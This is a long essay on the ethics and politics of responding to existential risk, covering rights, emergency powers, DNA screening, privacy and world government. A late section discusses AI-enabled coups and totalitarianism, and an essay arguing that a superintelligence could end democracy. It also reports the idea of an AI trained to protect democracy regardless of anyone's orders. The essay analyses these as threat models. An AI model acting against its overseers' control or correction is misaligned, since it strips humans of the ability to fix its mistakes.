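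Many philosophers distrust expected-value reasoning when the chance of success is tiny. Barrett and Schmidt describe a choice between saving a hundred people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble has the higher expected value, a thousand lives, yet many people find it fanatical to let a hundred people die for so slim a chance. Barrett and Schmidt think that institutions mostly escape this objection because they are much more likely to make a difference than an individual donor is. Their reply supports a treaty between great powers but does little to justify putting one more city under surveillance, which is less likely to make a difference.

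Huemer's sum also assumes that humanity will last a million years if it avoids this one risk. If every century instead carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, humanity could expect about nine more centuries, or 90 billion lives at 10 billion a century. The expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk would then be 90,000 lives instead of 100 million. This is awkward for Huemer, who thinks that technology will make extinction nearly certain unless something changes. On his own view, a measure has astronomical value only if it helps to end the danger for good.

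### Rights as limits on the sum

Many defenders of rights would reject the calculation even if its figures were correct. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do to a person, rather than as goods to add up. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. On this view, a government that imprisons 10,000 innocent people wrongs them whatever the expected gain. But Nozick declined to say whether the constraints still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror", which is the case at issue here.

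Threshold theories hold that a right takes priority over ordinary calculations of benefit but gives way once the harm at stake is great enough. Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, give the extreme example that someone might have a duty to submit to being tortured to death if nothing else would save a million innocent people from the same fate. They add that no law should require this, because the situation is so unlikely to arise. A sacrifice can therefore be right in an imaginable case without the state having a standing power to demand it.

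The usual objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If a million deaths justify torture, it seems strange that 999,999 do not. This may be no worse than the vagueness of many ordinary concepts. A more serious problem arises if the threshold applies to expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 trillion lives would then count as a loss of 100 million, so even a remote risk of extinction would pass the threshold and the right would protect nobody. A threshold theorist can avoid this by letting the state override the right only if catastrophe is reasonably likely otherwise and overriding the right would probably prevent it. The theorist can also exclude people who would never exist, since nobody violates the rights of a person who is never conceived. Even with them excluded, the deaths of 8 billion living people would pass any plausible threshold.

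People may also have a right that others not expose them to serious danger. If so, a person growing a virus in a kitchen wrongs the neighbours before anybody falls ill, and the police protect the neighbours' rights by stopping the work. However, the right cannot cover every risk, because it would then forbid ordinary activities such as driving.

It is also unclear what this right implies for the innocent. In the kitchen example, each resident has a one-in-ten-million chance of being an attacker. If an attack would kill a million people, each resident whom the police do not watch accounts for a tenth of an expected death. That figure is large, but it only reflects the police's uncertainty about who the attackers are. An innocent person who cooks in private imposes no such risk. The neighbours can demand that the police stop the five attackers. They can perhaps also demand that everyone else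 accept some inconvenience, as airports do when they search all passengers, but justifying a camera in every home takes a further argument.

Rights can also count in favour of restrictions. Schmidt's *The Freedom of Future People* discusses a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the cut in emissions until later. The delay would have forced much harsher limits on people's freedom in the future. The court weighed freedom now against freedom later without the constitution being suspended.

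### Mittiga's two kinds of legitimacy

The political theorist Ross Mittiga bases his argument on the duties of governments instead of the number of future people. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), he distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy, or right to rule. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its citizens safe, which includes securing food, water and shelter, preventing avoidable catastrophes, and remaining able to do so in future. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use its power in ways acceptable to the people it governs. Most people now think this involves democracy and individual rights, but standards have changed. The English writer Robert Filmer, for example, thought that a legitimate ruler was one who could trace his descent from Adam.

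In normal times a government can satisfy both requirements. When they conflict in an emergency, Mittiga gives priority to safety. He borrows Aristotle's idea that political society exists first to let people live and then to let them live well. Living well depends on survival, and democracy and rights cannot last long amid extreme scarcity or violence. He adds that liberal states already act on this priority. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the American Civil War, and many democracies restricted movement and assembly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

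Mittiga does not think that invoking safety entitles a government to do as it likes. In 2019 the Chilean government imposed martial law and extreme curfews in response to protests over a rise in metro fares. He judges this illegitimate because the government's own violence was the main source of the danger, and because it could have negotiated or offered social reforms. He presents his argument as a warning that societies should deal with threats early, while less drastic measures can still work.

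The argument from Aristotle shows that a society needs some security before it can have rights, but not that every gain in security is more important than every right. People need food before they can enjoy music, but it does not follow that they should give up all music for a little more food. Mittiga avoids the stronger conclusion by limiting his claim to serious and credible threats that a government cannot meet in any other way. Whether suspending rights is justified then depends mostly on whether those conditions are met, because the priority of safety settles few cases by itself.

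He also uses "authoritarian" for any rule that restricts rights, bypasses democratic procedure and concentrates power in the executive, so a temporary curfew under an elected government could qualify. His argument gives little support to authoritarian regimes in the stricter sense, and he has since said he opposes them.

### Emergencies and lasting dangers

In January 2025, the *Journal of Democracy* published an exchange about this argument, opening with *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* by Nomi Claire Lazar, a political theorist, and Jeremy Wallace, a scholar of Chinese politics. They hold that a government may use emergency powers only when a situation is urgent, dangerous, sudden and temporary, so that ordinary legislation is impossible or inadequate. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, but it has developed over decades and will last for many more, so legislatures have time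 to make laws. Calling it a crisis expresses a moral judgement, whereas declaring a legal emergency changes what a government may do. Lazar and Wallace compare the first to a declaration of love and the second to a marriage contract.

They also worry about governments using emergency powers to get round political deadlock. In the Weimar Republic, German presidents repeatedly ruled by decree when parliament could not agree, until this seemed normal and democracy seemed useless. The day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending basic civil liberties, which cleared Hitler's way to total power. In *Q&A with Professor Nomi Claire Lazar* (2023), Lazar told the Centre for Constitutional Studies that during India's emergency of 1975 to 1977, the prime minister's son Sanjay Gandhi used the lack of oversight to start a forced sterilisation programme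 that had millions of victims. These cases show how badly emergency rule can go, but not how often it does. Weimar also had mass unemployment and large parties that wanted to abolish democracy, and many countries have declared emergencies and later restored ordinary law.

Mittiga (*How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, 2025) replies that an emergency need not be sudden or brief. He imagines that scientists discover an asteroid that will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century and may well wipe out most life. Countries could prevent this, or at least limit the harm, but only if they started at once and worked together for decades. Mittiga thinks this would plainly be an emergency and could justify special legal measures.

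The asteroid example shows that a slow threat can be urgent, but it is less clear that anyone would need emergency powers to meet it, since parliaments would have decades to vote money, build spacecraft and negotiate treaties. The case is harder if they refuse. Lazar told the People Power Politics Podcast that democracies can deal with climate change but in some cases won't, or won't do it fast enough. The difference between being unable and being unwilling to act would be little comfort to someone in the asteroid's path, but it affects whether emergency powers are justified. A leader who acts after parliament has voted no is overruling the voters, rather than standing in for a parliament that had no time to meet.

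Suddenness is in any case an unclear test. A contributor to the law blog Balkinization (2023) points out that emergencies seldom begin suddenly or end neatly. Governments introduce emergency powers over weeks, months or years, and the measures tend to outlast the threat.

The danger from Bostrom's easily made weapon would arise suddenly but last as long as people remembered how to make it. By Lazar and Wallace's criteria, emergency powers could cover the first weeks. A legislature would then have time to write permanent rules. If those rules restricted rights, it would have to defend them as permanent restrictions, because calling them emergency measures would hide what citizens were giving up.

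The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Mittiga accepts that emergency powers must meet three tests, and says he drew on Lazar's earlier work in setting limits on them. The powers must be necessary, meaning that no other workable option is fast enough or large enough. They must have a reasonable chance of ending the emergency. And they must be proportionate, meaning that officials use them only as far as the threat requires and only in the areas it concerns. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that they are defending institutions as they stand.

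### Applying the tests to DNA orders

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and skilled scientists can build some viruses from it. In 2017 a Canadian team reported recreating horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail order. Many suppliers voluntarily compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check customers' identities. Suppose a government made these checks compulsory and also required all suppliers to report every order to a central database.

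Compulsory screening is arguably necessary, because a would-be attacker could otherwise go to a supplier that does not screen. The database needs a separate justification, because a supplier can check an order without telling the state. Its main advantage is that it could catch someone who split a dangerous sequence among several companies. If suppliers could detect this by exchanging encrypted alerts, the database would fail the necessity test.

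Screening would probably stop careless attackers who ordered a known virus. It would be less effective against people who owned a synthesis machine, bought from a country without the rule or designed a sequence unlike any on the list. Screening could lower the risk while it continued, but it could not end the danger. This counts against using an emergency power, which requires a reasonable prospect of ending the emergency. It matters less for an ordinary safety law, such as one requiring food inspections, which is expected only to reduce a risk.

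Proportionality depends on whom the measure affects and what happens to them. If customers placed a million orders a year and the screen wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a thousand customers would have to explain their work and wait for their DNA. In the kitchen example, the same error rate sent police to 50,000 innocent homes. The database is harder to defend because it would contain commercial secrets. Officials could also later use it for other purposes, though rules limiting access and requiring deletion would help with both problems.

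The result also depends on what officials weigh the costs against. If they used Huemer's figure, even a tiny reduction in risk would make the database, and nearly any other measure, look proportionate. Mittiga's version of the test is stricter because it allows only as much power as the task requires, so keeping records that do not help would fail however many future lives were at stake.

On this analysis, compulsory screening is justified but emergency powers are not, because legislatures have time to pass a law. If investigators traced an outbreak to mail-order DNA, however, a government could reasonably order suppliers to immediately stop shipping certain sequences and let the legislature review the order a few weeks later.

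### Whether there is a moral right to privacy

Screening DNA orders affects a limited group of customers, while mass surveillance would affect everyone. Persson and Savulescu deny that even monitoring everyone would violate a moral right to privacy, because they think no such right exists. They define it as a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about you that you want to keep to yourself or share with only a chosen few. They argue that people cannot have a duty to avoid acquiring beliefs, because this is something that happens to them and not an action under their direct control. People with their eyes open, for example, cannot help seeing what is in front of them. On this view, people can still have rights against some ways of getting information, such as burglary, and some ways of using it, such as blackmail.

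Persson and Savulescu's favourite illustration is the Christian God, who knows everything about everyone. If merely knowing people's secrets violated their rights, God would violate everyone's rights and could not be morally perfect, yet believers see no contradiction. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people object to bad ways of getting the knowledge and bad uses of it, and a perfect being would avoid both.

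The philosopher Jan Christoph Bublitz objected that a stalker and someone who gawks at a woman lying naked and helpless in the street both seem to violate the victim's privacy, even though neither needs to touch her or her property. Persson and Savulescu reply in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* that the gawker wrongs the woman by exploiting her situation. They add that the law may forbid stalking because people who follow someone for a long time probably plan to do something the victim would not want. They also note that Bublitz uses "right to privacy" differently, to mean a right against the unlicensed collection and use of private information.

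Bublitz's definition describes what is at stake in a surveillance state much better. A government that makes everyone wear a camera passes laws, installs equipment and punishes people who refuse. By Persson and Savulescu's own distinction between acquiring beliefs and acting to acquire them, citizens may object to all these actions. Officials are not morally perfect either, so citizens have reason to fear how they will use what they learn.

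Persson and Savulescu's denial of a right to privacy matters more when the means of surveillance seem harmless, for example if a government buys location records that phone companies already hold. Bublitz could object to the collection itself, whereas Persson and Savulescu would look for wrongdoing in how the government obtained or used the records. Their reasoning still allows strict legal limits. They accept that a state may restrict weapon ownership because owners might misuse their weapons, and for the same reason citizens could restrict the records a state may keep.

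### Who decides that the threat is real

All these tests assume that somebody has correctly judged the danger. Hobbes left that judgement to the sovereign and gave subjects almost no remedy if the sovereign got it wrong. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides when an exception to normal law exists. Lazar and Wallace reject this view, arguing that in constitutional democracies a competent authority declares an emergency under legal criteria, legislators normally have to consent and judges can review what the government does. Debate continues, though some of it happens after the government has acted.

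Mittiga replies that fossil fuel companies and other polluters have captured many of these authorities. He also points out that 2,364 jurisdictions, including 18 national governments, had declared a climate emergency by September 2024. Lazar and Wallace regard these declarations as mostly symbolic because they usually grant no new legal powers.

Claims of existential risk are especially hard for judges and legislators to check. They can find out whether a river has flooded, but they have no record of past extinctions against which to test a forecast that engineered viruses or AI will end civilisation, so they have to rely on a few specialists. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small group's values have shaped the whole field of existential risk research. Both worked in it, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and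 Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant outlook on existential risk the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that technology will produce beings with better lives than ours, the view that morality requires the greatest total well-being, and the belief that effects on the distant future usually matter most. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second. In a 2007 survey of a leading transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male. Cremer and Kemp also report that a handful of very rich donors have paid for much of the research.

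The group's values affect what it counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much technical progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They accept that an unusual view may be correct, but think it unwise to rely on one when the conclusions affect everybody.

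Their other concern is response risk, the danger that measures meant to prevent a catastrophe will cause harm on a similar scale. They think fear of extinction is easy to misuse because it seems to justify exceptional measures. Political scientists use the term securitisation for the process in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and normal limits on power then seem inappropriate. Schmelzle (2020), in *Menschheit als Argument*, uses the same theory to ask how politics would change if more people believed that civilisation was in danger. Terrorism is a milder precedent. Mittiga notes that the United States has been under a continuous state of emergency over it since 2001.

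Bostrom's defenders answer that Cremer and Kemp misread him. He claims only that there is a *pro tanto* reason for global surveillance. Putting stagnation and nuclear war in one category does not mean they are equally bad, just as calling two diseases fatal does not mean they kill equally many people. His argument about surveillance also does not depend on the techno-utopian approach, because devastation on the scale he describes would be a disaster under almost every moral theory.

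These replies answer much of the criticism of Bostrom's argument. They do less to answer the worry about response risk, because that risk depends on how governments use an argument. A minister who wants a surveillance system can quote the frightening scenario and leave out the qualifications.

### Citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp want more democratic deliberation about which risks to take and which to fear. Mittiga favours citizens' assemblies, ideally chosen by lot and given legal authority over climate policy. In these assemblies, ordinary people hear and question experts, deliberate and vote. They do not have to raise campaign money or win re-election, so they may find it easier to accept sacrifices now for benefits decades away. Random selection also addresses Cremer and Kemp's complaint about elites, because the definition they borrow describes an elite as a group with decision-making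 power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce.

Assemblies have handled divisive questions before. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters backed the change in a referendum the following year. France's 150-member climate convention produced 149 proposals by June 2020, but the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. Mittiga wants to give assemblies legal authority partly to prevent this. But voters cannot remove people chosen by lot at the next election, as they can a government. He accepts that his proposal might be both more democratic and more authoritarian than present arrangements.

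Secrecy is a particular problem when the subject is a weapon. An assembly deciding on controls on DNA would want to know how easily someone could build a virus, but explaining this in detail to a hundred strangers might spread the method. Organisers could give members only the experts' conclusions, but the members would then depend on the specialists they were meant to check. A partial solution is to let a few members examine the secret evidence under oath, with advisers they choose, and tell the others whether it supports the official account.

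Time is the other difficulty. The French convention took about nine months to reach its proposals, while in Bostrom's scenario there are perhaps only days to act. An assembly could still decide in advance what evidence would trigger special powers, which rights they could touch, when they would lapse and who could renew them. Lazar and Wallace describe a similar approach in the Canadian province of British Columbia. After the province ignored local knowledge during wildfires, the Tsilhqot'in Nation, an Indigenous people, pressed it to share responsibility for emergencies. Communities and officials now agree on plans and practise them before a fire starts. Lazar and Wallace admit that the system is still untested. Wildfires are also a familiar danger, whereas planners preparing for a weapon nobody has invented yet would have to write rules without knowing which materials or activities to cover.

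## The argument that concentrated power is itself an existential risk

Rules written in advance restrain a government only while it obeys them. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers what could happen if a world government stopped obeying them. He argues that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century ended for reasons that would not apply to a world government. He therefore asks people who want to unite the world against catastrophe to consider whether unification is the greater threat.

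### Why totalitarian states ended

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks that with a less aggressive foreign policy he would have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal only after their deaths. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and freed most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Communist rule was secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good, so economic failure did not force these changes. In Caplan's view, the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

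Succession was dangerous for these regimes partly because free countries existed. Senior officials saw for themselves that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as communist Albania did and North Korea still does, but it then learns little from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its future leaders would have no better country to compare it with and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

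Caplan admits he has very few cases, and he counts the whole Soviet collapse as basically one observation. North Korea fits his account badly. The Kim family has handed power from father to son twice, with a much richer democracy next door, and its nuclear weapons deter the neighbours who, on his account, should eventually have overwhelmed it. Communist Vietnam, not a democracy, also drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years. So a regime's survival may depend less than Caplan thinks on whether its neighbours are free, and more on whether it has any. A world government would have none, which supports his conclusion. But it could still break up from within, as the Mongol Empire did without a freer country to inspire it, when Möngke Khan died in 1259 and his relatives fought over the succession.

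Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government will probably start out democratic, but he worries that it could later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it to show that life could be better.

### Fear as a route to power

Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that the world faces a grave danger and that only great sacrifices can avert it. Communists saw such a danger in private property, and the Nazis in the decline of the "Aryan race". He can imagine extreme pessimism about the environment having the same effect. He concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he adds that few past problems were as intolerable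 as people thought at the time. His main example is poverty, which many countries escaped through gradual growth, but poverty is a poor comparison for a virus that could kill billions within months.

The investor Peter Thiel gives a religious version of this warning. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that the Antichrist, the deceiver who rules the world in some Christian prophecies, would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. In his account, frightened people would then accept a global state in return for safety. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, and Douthat asked whether such a ruler might use the tools his companies build. Thiel said he did not think he was helping to bring this about.

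So far, fear of catastrophe has not united the world. Scientists and politicians have warned of nuclear destruction since 1945, while the United Nations has grown from 51 member states to 193, mainly because empires broke up. Fear has done more to expand the powers of individual governments, for example through emergency laws against terrorism. Thiel's scenario would require the great powers to fear a danger more than they distrust one another.

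### How likely a lasting tyranny is

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. If cheap, accurate genetic tests for personality become available, his estimate is 3 per cent where parents remain free to decide how to use them and 10 per cent where governments regulate them extensively, because a government could use them to breed obedient citizens.

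These figures are one economist's judgements, meant to clarify disagreements, and they do not fit together well. If the only possible outcomes were a world government or a world that kept all its countries, an overall risk of 5 per cent would imply about a 20 per cent chance of world government. Allowing for partial mergers would lower that chance. Yet Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means even 50 per cent, world government alone would contribute a risk of 12.5 per cent. He could reconcile the figures by assuming that most world governments would be loose federations of independent countries, but his warning would then apply to only some world governments.

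In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. It multiplies guesses at the chances that powerful AI makes it technically possible for someone to entrench their rule indefinitely, that someone tries, and that the attempt succeeds. In *Stable totalitarianism*, a version of the same article for the Effective Altruism Forum, the charity puts the chance of success at 5 per cent if entrenchment is possible and someone tries, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. For the overall risk to be below 1 per cent, the chance that both of those conditions hold must be below 20 per cent.

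The two estimates are compatible even though they differ by at least a factor of five, because they cover different periods. A constant risk of about 0.5 per cent per century adds up to about 5 per cent over a thousand years. Caplan expects the danger to come from countries merging over centuries, whereas 80,000 Hours is mainly concerned with AI in the coming decades. Both estimates are guesses, so their compatibility does not confirm either one. Caplan does not treat his own as a reason for alarm, and wrote in a post on the blog site Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

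By Ord's definition, a tyranny that lasted a thousand years would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article quotes his view that it would be only a dark age if people could still build a good future afterwards. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate includes dark ages of this kind, so it probably overstates the existential risk.

### Surveillance that a later government inherits

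A tyranny could start more easily if an earlier government had already built the tools it needed. William Binney, a former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA), warned in 2012 that the agency's data collection had brought the United States close to a "turnkey totalitarian state". He meant that a future government would only have to switch on equipment that was already in place. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* applies the phrase to Bostrom's plan for worldwide surveillance, as Bostrom himself did. To address this danger, he proposed requiring the consent of several independent bodies and building the system carefully before a crisis.

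American experience gives some support to creating surveillance powers in calm times. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The NSA then secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years, and Congress stopped it only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. Congress might have set tighter limits from the start if it had legislated in a calmer period.

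In the 1930s, while the country was at peace, Dutch officials built an unusually thorough population register for ordinary administration, and it recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews were dead by the end of the war, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians give several other reasons for the difference, but the register clearly made the search easier. A rule requiring several Dutch bodies to consent to its use would not have stopped an occupier who controlled all of them. Such rules are more useful against a single rogue agency.

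Building the system early also creates a risk of abuse even if the crisis never comes. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a crisis in the next fifty years will lead a frightened government to build mass surveillance, and a 30 per cent chance that this would end in tyranny. Waiting then carries a 6 per cent risk of tyranny. A system built now is safer only if its own risk over the same fifty years is below 6 per cent, or about 0.12 per cent a year. A risk of 0.5 per cent a year would add up to 22 per cent over that period. This calculation leaves out the chance that the early system would prevent the catastrophe. Even so, Bostrom's claim that building early could spare people a worse system is convincing only if the crisis is very likely or the safeguards are extremely good.

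### Whether a world government would make people safer

Bostrom's case for global governance is persuasive only if the authority would use its power against the dangers that justified it. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. To prevent disasters for centuries, it would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and blame scapegoats. It would also suppress harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals, because a static society is easier to control, and it would build dangerous technology of its own. Bostrom suggests that a global authority could keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break away, and his surveillance system would need an AI that watched everyone on Earth.

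Tabarrok also doubts that a world government would solve collective action problems. Most governments already have the power to end wasteful farm subsidies, for example, but they keep paying them because the farmers who benefit are organised and the taxpayers who lose barely notice. In a world state, the cost of a subsidy could be spread over billions more people, and each voter would have even less reason to pay attention. A world state's mistakes would be harder to correct. If it banned the research that would have led to a vaccine, no laboratory elsewhere could continue it.

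These are good reasons to think that a world government could make things worse, but Tabarrok needs more support for his claim that it probably would. He supposes, for example, that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resist such a state, and that executing them could be a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom has in mind. But most dictatorships frighten or imprison their opponents and kill only some of them. Even Mao's Great Leap Forward starved to death about 30 million people, less than 5 per cent of China's population. A world government would have to be nearly as murderous as the Khmer Rouge to kill 15 per cent.

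Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Bostrom analyses global surveillance more than he recommends it, and that strong surveillance could be temporary and cover only certain activities. Tabarrok answered that Bostrom does recommend it if existential risk is the only concern, and that a government with such a system would not necessarily use it to stop a pandemic. Temporary surveillance might be enough if a vaccine were on the way, but it would not be enough if a weapon remained easy to make and there were no defence against it.

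Tabarrok accepts that more modest arrangements, such as international monitoring of nuclear technology, can reduce risk. *The Time of Perils* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that a world system of governance would make extinction significantly less likely. It defines such a system as institutions and norms that settle disputes, build trust and reduce rivalry between great powers. A set of strong treaties could meet this definition, so the paper's conclusion does not contradict Tabarrok's case against a global surveillance state.

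### What AI changes

Tyrants have always needed helpers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and had even more informers. Helpers sometimes refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But refusal does not always work. When a Chinese general declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government sent other commanders.

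Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI could remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so openly. Personal AI agents that had learned about their users for years could shape those users' opinions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that a leader who now needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials to seize power could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person.

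This weakens both checks that Caplan relied on. He thought better surveillance would do little to prolong a regime, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He saw the real threat as a secret sceptic inside the party who might one day lead it. If machines did the party's work, there would be fewer such sceptics. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could even direct an AI to go on ruling after the dictator's death, with error correction to keep its goals from drifting. However, this assumes that engineers can give an AI a fixed goal and be sure it will pursue that goal for centuries. Nobody can do this reliably today, and an AI that departed from the dictator's instructions might free the population or kill everyone.

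Caplan's other check was independent countries. He thought it very unlikely that one country could use a technical breakthrough to take over the world, because modern communications would help others catch up. Amodei is less confident, because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models showed that the gaps are small at present, but a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI research sped up. Amodei also fears that several powers with equally good AI could each repress their own people indefinitely. If he is right, Caplan's estimate of 0.1 per cent for a world that keeps its countries is probably too low.

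*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) extends the argument to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every field. Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first one, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The AI could defeat any troops the president sent, and DARPA could refuse if Congress ordered it to hand over control. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to, and the same would be true in any country.

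The essay offers two possible ways to avoid this risk. AI might advance slowly and spread widely, so that no new model could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or developers might train a superintelligence to protect liberal democracy regardless of anyone's orders, but then nobody could correct a mistake in its training.

Some readers replied that the government would probably take control of such a project before it got that far, and that several superintelligences might keep one another in check. One pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not use it to take over. But Oppenheimer would have needed thousands of willing helpers, because a bomb cannot patrol streets or collect taxes. The objection about several superintelligences is better, because the argument requires one AI to be both far ahead of all the others and obedient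 to very few people.

Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead in AI while limiting their own use of it. They would deny China advanced chips and use AI for defence, but not for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, perhaps giving judges an off switch for those that armies use abroad, and stopping government agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk from private companies. Anthropic sells AI to the US government and competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in some of these policies, although he also names AI companies among those that might seize power. If superintelligence would let a few people overrule a legislature, these limits must be in force before it arrives for a democratic lead to protect freedom.

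### Comparing the two risks

Amodei warns that AI could help terrorists kill millions of people with a biological weapon, and that overreacting to this danger could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. To compare these dangers, suppose the risk of extinction is *C*, and a proposed measure would remove a share *f* of that risk but add a risk *T* of permanent tyranny. If permanent tyranny is *w* times as bad as extinction, and we consider only these two risks, the measure is worth taking when *fC* is greater than *wT*.

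Suppose the extinction risk is 10 per cent, the measure halves it, and permanent tyranny is 0.8 times as bad as extinction. The measure removes 5 percentage points of extinction risk, so it is worth taking if it adds less than 6.25 points (5 ÷ 0.8) to the risk of tyranny. If the extinction risk is 1 per cent, the limit is 0.625 points. The table gives the limit for other weights on tyranny, again for a measure that halves the extinction risk.

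| How bad tyranny is (extinction = 1) | Limit if extinction risk is 10% | Limit if extinction risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | 1 point |
| 0.8 | 6.25 points | 0.625 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 1.5 | 3.3 points | 0.33 points |

The result also depends on what other measures could reduce the risk. If air filters and vaccines had already cut it from 10 per cent to 6, surveillance that brought it down to 5 would remove only one point. With a weight of 0.8, the limit would fall from 6.25 points to 1.25.

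People who accept all of Caplan's figures can still disagree about his conclusion, because it also depends on how much extinction risk a world government would remove. Moving from a world that keeps its countries to a world with only one raises his estimate of the risk of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1 to 25 per cent. If that outcome is weighted at 0.8 of extinction, a world government would have to remove about 20 points of extinction risk over the same thousand years to be worthwhile. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high for ten centuries, which he does not expect, halving it in each century would remove about 26 points, which is enough to justify a world government. If the risk were 2 per cent a century, halving it would remove only about 9 points, which is not enough.

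Nobody knows any of the four inputs. An estimate of *C* cannot be tested against past cases. There has never been a world government, so there is no record of how often one turns into a tyranny from which to estimate *T*. Tabarrok disputes even the sign of *f*, because he thinks a global surveillance state would add to the risk it was meant to remove. If he is right, no value of *w* could justify such a state.

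The weight *w* is partly a moral judgement. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put *w* above 1. But he also imagines a regime that uses drugs or genetic engineering to make people docile, so that they obey willingly and the government hardly needs violence. Someone who cares only about suffering might give that world a weight near zero, while someone who values freedom for its own sake might rate it almost as bad as extinction.

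## What formal models say about coordination under central and divided power

How much danger a world government would remove depends on what it could do that independent states cannot. Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study this question.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gave the standard account of why groups fail to act. Suppose that every $1 million spent on watching for new diseases prevents $10 million of damage, and that all the countries involved share the benefit equally. With five countries, each gains $2 million from its own $1 million, so it pays. With 195, each gains only about $51,000, so none pays, although together they would get back ten times what they spent. Early warning is a public good, because countries benefit from it whether or not they paid. Olson concluded that large groups supply too little of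 such goods unless somebody forces members to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so. The exception is a group with one very large member. A country that would suffer a quarter of the damage gains $2.5 million from its own $1 million, so it pays even though the others contribute nothing.

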